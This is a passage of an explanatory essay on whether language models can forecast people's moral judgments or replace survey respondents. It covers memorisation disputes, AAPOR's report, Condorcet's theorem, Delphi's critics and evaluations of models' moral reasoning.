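A model can also match people's judgments because its training text contained the test. The correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2023 paper in which Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two co-authors had the model rate 464 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies. They suggested that models might stand in for human participants in some studies. But psychologists had already published the scenarios, so GPT-3.5's training text may have included them or discussions of them.

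Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, enough to alter the meaning while leaving most of the text the same. Then they randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models gave their own ratings of both. The table shows the average ratings for some of the pairs:

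| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners | *Rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a *shortcut* during a marathon in order to win | *Ran on the course* in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray *cats* | Set traps to kill *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
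| Closed the lift door on an elderly *neighbour* | On an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording moved people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. The two models that changed their ratings most were Llama 3.1 70B (1.18) and Centaur (1.25), a version of Llama trained on ten million human responses from psychology experiments. Centaur's extra training made little difference here.

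Schröder and colleagues conclude that models carry their answers over to new cases when the wording is similar, even if the meaning is not. They consider this a fatal problem for simulated participants, because researchers usually run studies to learn how people respond to something new. Their results fit a model that has memorised the original scenarios, but would also fit one that had never seen them and gave too little weight to one changed word.

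In 2026 Dillion and colleagues replied that some of the new scenarios made no sense, such as one about a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People rated the critics' reworded versions as more confusing than the originals, with an average of 2.70 compared with 1.45. People also disagreed more about how moral the reworded versions were, and the models' errors were larger on scenarios that people found confusing or disagreed about.

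The critics' own data offer some support for this. One scenario originally described someone who helped a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection. In the changed version, the person helped him *into* the intersection, and people gave that person an average rating of 1.76, on the ethical side. Some participants probably missed the change, which is the same mistake the critics attribute to the models.

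The 72 reworded scenarios in Dillion and colleagues' set of 144 are a fairer test. They differ from the originals in features such as how much harm the act did, whether the person intended it, and how vulnerable the victim was. People found them nearly as clear as the originals (1.58 against 1.44). The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95 on the reworded scenarios and 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios, a difference that could be due to chance.

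Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models can't explain the reply's better result. The two models' correlations with people's judgments were 0.46 and 0.53 on the critics' reworded scenarios, and 0.89 and 0.94 on the reply's new scenarios. Most of that difference probably comes from the scenarios, although the prompts also differed. For instance, the critics' prompt included some example ratings.

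The reply therefore makes it unlikely that memorisation alone explains why the models did well on the old scenarios, but it leaves several other possibilities open.

Confusing wording may not account for all of the models' errors on the critics' scenarios. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. After Dillion and colleagues adjusted for how confusing people found the scenarios, the gap was 0.63 points and still statistically significant. When they also adjusted for how much people disagreed, the gap fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95 per cent interval for this last estimate runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to the full original gap.

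The second adjustment is also debatable. People's ratings can vary because a scenario is badly written or because it poses a hard moral question. Adjusting for disagreement removes both kinds of variation, and Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that models do worse on harder cases, which is the main concern for anyone interested in contested dilemmas.

Some of the critics' clearest examples also remain valid. GPT-4o-mini missed people's average rating by more than 5 points both for running on the course during a marathon and for campaigning to free people who are guilty, and neither scenario is confusing.

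A high correlation on reworded scenarios is also weaker evidence if the rewording barely changed people's ratings, because a model could then do well by repeating its rating of the original. Comparing how much each change shifted people's ratings and models' ratings, as Schröder and colleagues did, would test this. Dillion and colleagues say they did not test formatting changes or wording designed to trick a model.

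In both studies the models gave their own ratings of the scenarios, so neither side's correlations measure how well models answer when asked how most people would judge them. In the reply, though, GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. An evaluator could use such estimates to find badly written dilemmas before paying anyone to judge them.

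### Using models in place of survey respondents

If a model could reliably predict how people would answer, pollsters might not need to ask them. That is attractive because response rates have fallen and interviews can be expensive. Pew got answers from 36 per cent of the people it tried to reach in 1997 but only 9 per cent in 2012, according to Chu and colleagues, and a national survey of Americans can cost from $10 to $1,000 per interview. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* says that roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans now answer a pollster's calls and texts, and that Gallup has begun to research simulated respondents.

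When few people answer a survey, those who do may be unusual, so it would be unfair to compare a model with an ideal survey. But a model's training text also comes only from people who chose to write. Pollsters know whom they tried to reach and can give more weight to groups that rarely answer, while nobody has a comparable list of the people who didn't write on the internet.

Direct tests have been discouraging. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, tests persona prompting based on real people's demographic and political traits. According to the results quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the true percentages by 4 to 23 points on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would support for Congress. The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and the error reached 15 points for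 Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. The models almost never answered "don't know", while about 3 per cent of people did. Verasight, which published the test, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the figures are consistent with independent research on persona prompting.

Rothschild and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which models predicted people's answers better from transcripts of interviews with them than from a list of their traits. However, this method requires long interviews with each of the people whose answers the model predicts.

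*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* attributes to Harding and colleagues another argument against replacing human participants, one that doesn't depend on how accurate the models are. However well a model has done so far, researchers can't know that it is right about a new question without collecting human answers, and once they have those, they no longer need the model's. This is persuasive for a single question but less so for a large set of similar ones, where researchers could survey people on 50 dilemmas and use the model for another 500. That approach works only if the model's accuracy on the 50 carries over to the 500, and the dispute about reworded scenarios shows how hard that is to establish, even when the new cases differ from the old by one word.

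The most relevant current statement from a professional body is the report by Rothschild and colleagues, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research commissioned and released in May 2026 (AAPOR, 2026). The association's executive council accepted the report, but the opinions in it are those of the 13 task force members and not necessarily the council's.

Rothschild and colleagues first question whether a model's answers are public opinion at all. A survey response is something that a person said, while a simulated one is an estimate of what somebody might say. They prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples", because no sampling takes place. They then distinguish three uses:

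| Use | Example | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a questionnaire before people see it | Finding an ambiguous question or a broken sequence of questions | Helpful for catching design faults early |
| Filling gaps in human data | Estimating the views of a group with few respondents | Riskier, especially where there are few human answers to constrain the estimate |
| Replacing respondents altogether | Selling a "sample" with no people in it | Particularly risky, because plausible results may not reflect real opinion |

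They add that models are probably least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to survey. If so, replacing these respondents with models would save the most money but also produce the largest errors. They also warn that developers can change a model without notice. A model that gets the percentages right on individual questions may still be wrong about how answers correlate, such as whether people who approve of pulling the lever also approve of pushing the man.

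Chu and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that text can predict opinion, but they say their findings do not imply that models can replace surveys. Rothschild and colleagues expect AI to change survey research without replacing it. They want researchers who use AI to disclose which tasks it performed, how they checked its work, and how many human respondents took part.

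## Deciding whether a majority answer can guide action

Suppose a model predicts that most people would judge it permissible to pull the lever in the switch case, and a survey confirms the prediction. Someone who wants to know whether to pull it might reason like this:

1. Most people judge it permissible to pull the lever.
2. Therefore, it is permissible to pull the lever.

The argument moves from people's opinions in line 1 to the act itself in line 2, so it needs a premise to connect them, such as "whatever most people judge permissible is permissible". LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, finds the same gap in tests that grade AI systems against surveys of moral opinion. These tests use a sociological fact, what people say they would prefer, as a stand-in for a moral one.

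The premise that majority opinion determines whether an act is permissible is very hard to defend as a general rule. It implies that slavery was permissible where most people accepted it, and that anyone who condemned it was mistaken until enough others agreed. The rule also has to specify whose majority counts, because majorities on the footbridge case differ between countries, which would make pushing the man both permissible and impermissible. A moral relativist can avoid this contradiction by saying that pushing him is permissible in some societies and impermissible in others, but must still accept that slavery was permissible in societies where most people accepted it.

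Weaker premises are more plausible, and they support weaker conclusions.

| Premise | What a majority for "permissible" would justify |
|---|---|
| Most people are usually right about such cases | More confidence that the act is permissible |
| A fair vote gives a public rule authority | Following a rule that allows the act, even if one disagrees with it |
| Common intuitions are a starting point for moral reasoning | Looking for a principle that explains the verdict, and rejecting the verdict if none holds up |

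### Majorities as evidence

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If all the voters judge independently, and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to choose the correct answer. For 101 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that the majority is right is

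$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98 .$$

If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the chance that the majority is right falls to about 2 per cent. Relying on the theorem therefore requires knowing whether people are right more than half the time about the kind of question at hand.

For some questions, we can check how accurate a group's answer is. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because a moral question has no single answer that anyone can verify. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers, but even someone who is sure that they do has no independent way to check those answers,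 and so has no record of how often people are right about contested dilemmas.

The assumption of independence causes even more trouble. Take dilemma B again, and suppose that 580 of 1,000 respondents call the act permissible and 420 disagree. If each respondent were independently right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer was correct, these votes would multiply the odds that the act is permissible by

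$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{580-420}=1.5^{160}\approx 10^{28}.$$

A 58 per cent majority does not justify high confidence in an answer to a hard moral question, because people who share an upbringing, a religion or a prejudice tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared prejudice affects 20 per cent of dilemmas. Each person is right 20 per cent of the time on those and 70 per cent of the time on the rest, which is still 60 per cent overall, as in the first example. The majority of a large group will be right on nearly all of the unaffected dilemmas and wrong on nearly all of the affected ones, where adding voters only makes the wrong answer look more secure. The majority's accuracy therefore stays at about 80 per cent however many more people vote.

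Majority opinions can also contradict each other. Suppose three people agree that a man acted wrongly if and only if the loss he caused was serious and he could have prevented it.

| | Was the loss serious? | Could he have prevented it? | Did he act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the three majority answers are not, so at least one majority answer must be wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar raise this in *Beyond Verdicts* as a general problem for anyone who combines a population's judgements into a standard for models. A model could predict all three majorities correctly and still give its user inconsistent advice.

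A forecast adds its own errors to the majority's. If a model identifies the majority answer 80 per cent of the time, and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the model's answer is morally right with probability

$$0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.3=0.62,$$

assuming two possible answers and unrelated errors. The 0.7 is the figure that nobody knows how to measure.

Widespread agreement can still be some evidence that a judgment is right. It counts for more when the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests and have thought about the question, because they are then less likely to share a mistake. Someone who finds that nearly everybody rejects her conclusion has good reason to check her argument again, but she has much less reason if people split 58 to 42.

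### Majorities as a source of authority for public rules

A majority vote can matter even if the majority has no special insight. A country with self-driving cars needs some rule for how they should behave in a crash, and people disagree about what it should be. A vote gives everyone an equal say, which leaving the choice to manufacturers would not. Those who lose the vote can still have a reason to follow the rule, just as someone outvoted on a speed limit can have a reason to obey it while thinking it is too low.

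In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a voting system for moral dilemmas. It learns people's preferences from their answers on the Moral Machine website. When a new dilemma comes up, the system predicts what those people would prefer and combines the predictions into a collective choice.

LaCroix objects to using the Moral Machine data to automate decisions. He argues that philosophers use dilemmas to bring out conflicting intuitions, and that a dilemma does not come with a correct answer. This objection is strong against a system that is supposed to find the right answer, but weaker against a voting procedure, which only has to produce a decision that people have reason to accept.

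Talat and colleagues' objection applies to voting procedures too. They call a moral standard derived from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting people take part or argue back. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose between two outcomes, but they did not debate a law and could not change their votes after hearing the other side. The site also had no button for treating both groups equally, so its results could have produced a rule that most visitors would have rejected.

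Even a fair vote can produce an unjust result. Talat and colleagues say that hostility towards Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A vote to exclude Roma families from housing would be unjust however large the majority. Many democracies protect certain rights from ordinary majorities partly for this reason.

A language model's forecast has even less authority than a website poll, because nobody in the population has taken part. Suppose a city council asks a model whether residents would support closing a shelter, gets a confident "yes", and closes it without consulting anyone. Even if the forecast was accurate, the residents lost the chance to hear from the people who sleep there and perhaps reconsider. The council could reasonably have used the forecast to plan a consultation, for instance by identifying the options residents were likely to find most objectionable.

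### Common intuitions as inputs to moral reasoning

The philosopher John Rawls gave common moral judgements a more limited role. In 1951 he proposed looking for principles that account for the judgements people make about particular cases. He later added that the principles must also be able to correct those judgements. This method, known as reflective equilibrium, is to adjust both until they fit together.

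In the trolley cases, fewer people approve of pushing the man than of pulling the lever. One possible explanation is that it is wrong to use a person's body to save others. But most participants in the study of 42 countries accepted the sacrifice in the loop case, where the one person's body also stops the trolley. The principle conflicts with that verdict, so a person must either reject the verdict or find a better principle.

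A verdict can also lose support once people understand what influences it. In Bago and colleagues' study, people judged a sacrifice more harshly when the agent used a pole instead of a switch. It is hard to see why the pole should matter in itself. Someone who decides that it doesn't has a reason to give less weight to her reaction against pushing.

On this approach, a majority verdict is something to explain, and the exact size of the majority matters little. An argument about using people as a means is no better when 70 per cent of people accept its conclusion than when 58 per cent do. A model's forecast is most useful here when it shows someone an intuition she doesn't share, since she can usually consult her own intuitions without a model.

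### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, the research system that returned verdicts such as "it's wrong", was an early case of a description of opinion that looked like advice. Its makers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, started with a language model trained to answer common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgements they assembled from existing datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). The judgements came from crowdworkers, and Talat and colleagues note that all the datasets took at least some of their situations from Reddit.

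The researchers enlarged the collection by rewording entries, so the 1.7 million examples come from a smaller number of human judgements. For example, they reworded "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a version that called the act rude, and trained Delphi to disagree with that version.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8 per cent accurate on examples it had not seen in training. This figure averages two tests in which crowdworkers rated whether Delphi's written verdicts were plausible. When Delphi classified acts as good, bad or up to the individual, it matched the collection's label 80.4 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 40.6 per cent.

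The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi's answers were that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was acceptable but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. The website had a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

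Talat, Blix and colleagues first responded to Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (November 2021). In their fuller 2022 critique, they object more to the task itself than to embarrassing answers. Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a program's answer of "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever its makers intended. They argue that if the aim were only to describe opinion, researchers should compare the method with surveys and other established methods.

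People disagree about moral questions, so a description of public opinion should include conflicting judgements. But a system that gives one verdict per question has to reduce that disagreement to a single answer, which makes the prevailing view look correct. Some of the training judgements also weren't about morality. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical.

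Talat and colleagues also ask who is responsible for a verdict. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgement, but once a model combines many judgements into a verdict on a new case, there may be nobody who holds that view and can answer for it. They conclude that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy".

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is more careful. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and says the training judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers. The researchers say they do not necessarily endorse those judgements, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. They present Delphi as the first half of Rawls's method, collecting common judgements that principles of justice should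 then correct.

This reply answers part of the critique, because predicting what a named group would say is a legitimate research aim, and an evaluator who asks a majority question shares it. But the reply describes the researchers' intentions, and the person who typed in a question saw only "it's wrong". If Delphi had answered "most of the American crowdworkers in our data would call this wrong", much of the objection about prescriptions would no longer apply. The paper also still says that Delphi assesses whether "general society" agrees with a statement, which is a far broader claim than its sample supports.

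Attempts to correct Delphi show that forecasting opinion can conflict with improving it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for each of 213 social groups, using sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". It failed in 1.3 per cent of cases, but in only 0.2 per cent when the sentence said that people *should* have the right. Delphi may therefore have made some of the original errors because it treated a moral claim as a description of the world.

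In another experiment, the researchers combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. This improved performance on a set of morally charged trick questions by 3.7 per cent but reduced accuracy on the crowdworkers' judgements by 2 per cent. That result may be good for a system that filters harmful text, but it is bad for forecasting majority opinion, because an accurate forecast has to include any prejudice that most people in a place hold.

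### Matching people's verdicts is weak evidence of moral competence

Researchers often treat a model's agreement with people as a sign that it can reason about morality. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations and tallied what they examined.

| What the evaluation examined | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Whether the verdicts matched a reference standard | 52 |
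| The model's reasons for its verdicts | 33 |
| The quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether the verdicts fell within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
| Whether the stated reasons actually grounded the verdict | 0 |

Their main objection to matching is that reasonable people disagree about many moral problems, so there is often no single correct verdict to match. They would rather test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This is a better description of what people want from an adviser, but an evaluator still has to make a moral judgement about which verdicts are unreasonable.

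*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting verdicts with predicting how people answer mathematics questions. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller. A program that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat this mistake, so its score would not show that it could do mathematics. Similarly, a correct answer to the majority question shows only knowledge of people's opinions. As the toll-booth example showed, a model can also reach people's verdict for reasons they would not give.

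Kilov and colleagues tested moral reasoning more directly. They asked six models and people without philosophical training to identify which features of a case mattered, say how much each mattered, explain why, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers. On 12 cases from published research, no model did worse than the untrained people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

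The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did worse than the untrained people at picking out the important facts. The researchers' estimates imply that raters would have preferred Claude's answer about 53 per cent of the time on the published cases and about 41 per cent on the new ones.

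The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer, so "worse than people" is too harsh a summary. This selection doesn't explain why Claude's results fell, because the researchers selected human answers in both experiments. The two sets of cases differed in several ways, and the models are now old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. But most dilemmas in evaluations come with the important facts already picked out, and people who ask for advice often don't know which facts are important.

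### A model's own view is no oracle either

If a majority forecast can't settle what is right, asking the model for its own verdict doesn't settle it either. That verdict depends on choices developers made in post-training, and it differs between models. On the same Reddit posts, Llama 2 usually found the poster at fault and Claude Haiku rarely did. They can't both be reliable guides to what is right, and the verdicts alone don't show which one, if either, is.

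Models can also disagree with themselves. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary of recent research, describes a 2024 study of 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The leading models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Suppose that each dilemma did have one right answer. Whenever two wordings produced opposite verdicts, one verdict would have to be wrong, so if $a$ is the rate of agreement between two wordings, average accuracy could be at most

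$$a+\frac{1-a}{2}=\frac{1+a}{2}.$$

That is 80 to 90 per cent for these models, even if they were right every time they agreed with themselves.

The general principles a model endorses are no more dependable. In another study that MINT Lab describes, the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in a questionnaire explained 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their judgements of particular cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. The values these models stated would therefore have been a poor predictor of their advice. All of these models are out of date, so an evaluator would have to repeat the checks on a current one.

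### How people respond to moral advice from models

Inconsistent advice does more harm when people act on it. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested how ChatGPT's advice on trolley problems affected people who read it. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reports that the advice varied from one prompt to the next and sometimes contradicted itself, yet people who read it were more likely to take the position it recommended than a similar group who had not read it. The readers did not believe that the advice had swayed them.

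People may also think highly of a model's moral advice. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to moral questions with those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times*'s ethics column. According to *Scientific American*'s account of the preprint, people rated the model's advice as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than his.

These ratings measure how expert the advice seemed, not how good it was. Scientific American cites experiments with a word-search game in which people advised by the best players did no better than people advised by weak ones. Kilov and colleagues' raters rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's. Either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases, or people without it have trouble recognising when it does. If the second explanation is right, a high rating from the public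 is weak evidence that a model's advice is sound.

Neither experiment tested forecasts of majority opinion. A forecast such as "Most people would call this acceptable" might influence users less than a direct verdict because it leaves the decision to them, or more because people often want to do what others approve of. An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning people to read a forecast, a verdict or neither before they judge a case.

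### What a model can still contribute

A model can be useful without being an authority, because it can quickly list considerations that a person has missed and can check for herself. Suppose a woman has learned that her friend's boyfriend is cheating and is wondering whether to tell her friend. The model's output might include questions that are worth asking regardless of their source, such as how sure she is, whether her friend's health is at risk, and whether her friend has ever said that she would want to know.

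The woman can also check whether an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, even if the model's stated reasons did not produce its verdict. But she needs to ask for the best case on each side, because a one-sided list of reasons can mislead her even if every reason on it is correct.

A forecast of what most people think can also supply a fact that the right answer depends on. If most people would want a friend to tell them something, that is some evidence that a particular friend would want to be told too. Similarly, whether a gesture is rude depends largely on how people take it. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although people there consider it unclean. A guest who relied on that answer could have insulted her hosts. The moral premise in cases of manners is that one shouldn't offend people needlessly. The forecast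 is used only to predict what would offend them, so nobody has to assume that the majority is right about morality.

The model works only with what the user tells it. If the woman leaves out that her friend once asked her to stay out of the relationship, the model's list may look complete but lack the most important item. The user can partly remedy this by asking the model what further information would change its answer. Scientific American says that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness as well as instruction, and suggests asking a friend too.

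### Reporting a majority without endorsing it

Anyone who reports a forecast should say whose judgment it predicts, say whether those people have been asked, and put any moral conclusion in a separate sentence. The surveys and cases in these examples are invented.

| Situation | Wording that endorses the majority | Wording that reports it |
|---|---|---|
| A survey has covered the case | "Pulling the lever is acceptable." | "In a 2025 survey of US adults, 58 per cent called pulling the lever acceptable and 42 per cent did not." |
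| No survey has covered it | "People agree that this is fine." | "The model predicts that a small majority of US adults would call this acceptable. No survey has tested the prediction." |
| The user asks what to do | "You should tell her, as anyone would." | "Most people would probably say that you should tell her. They don't know that she asked you to stay out of it, and you have to decide how much that matters." |
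| The majority view is a prejudice | "It is understandable to turn down a Roma tenant." | "Most residents would probably approve of turning down a Roma tenant. Their approval does not make it fair." |
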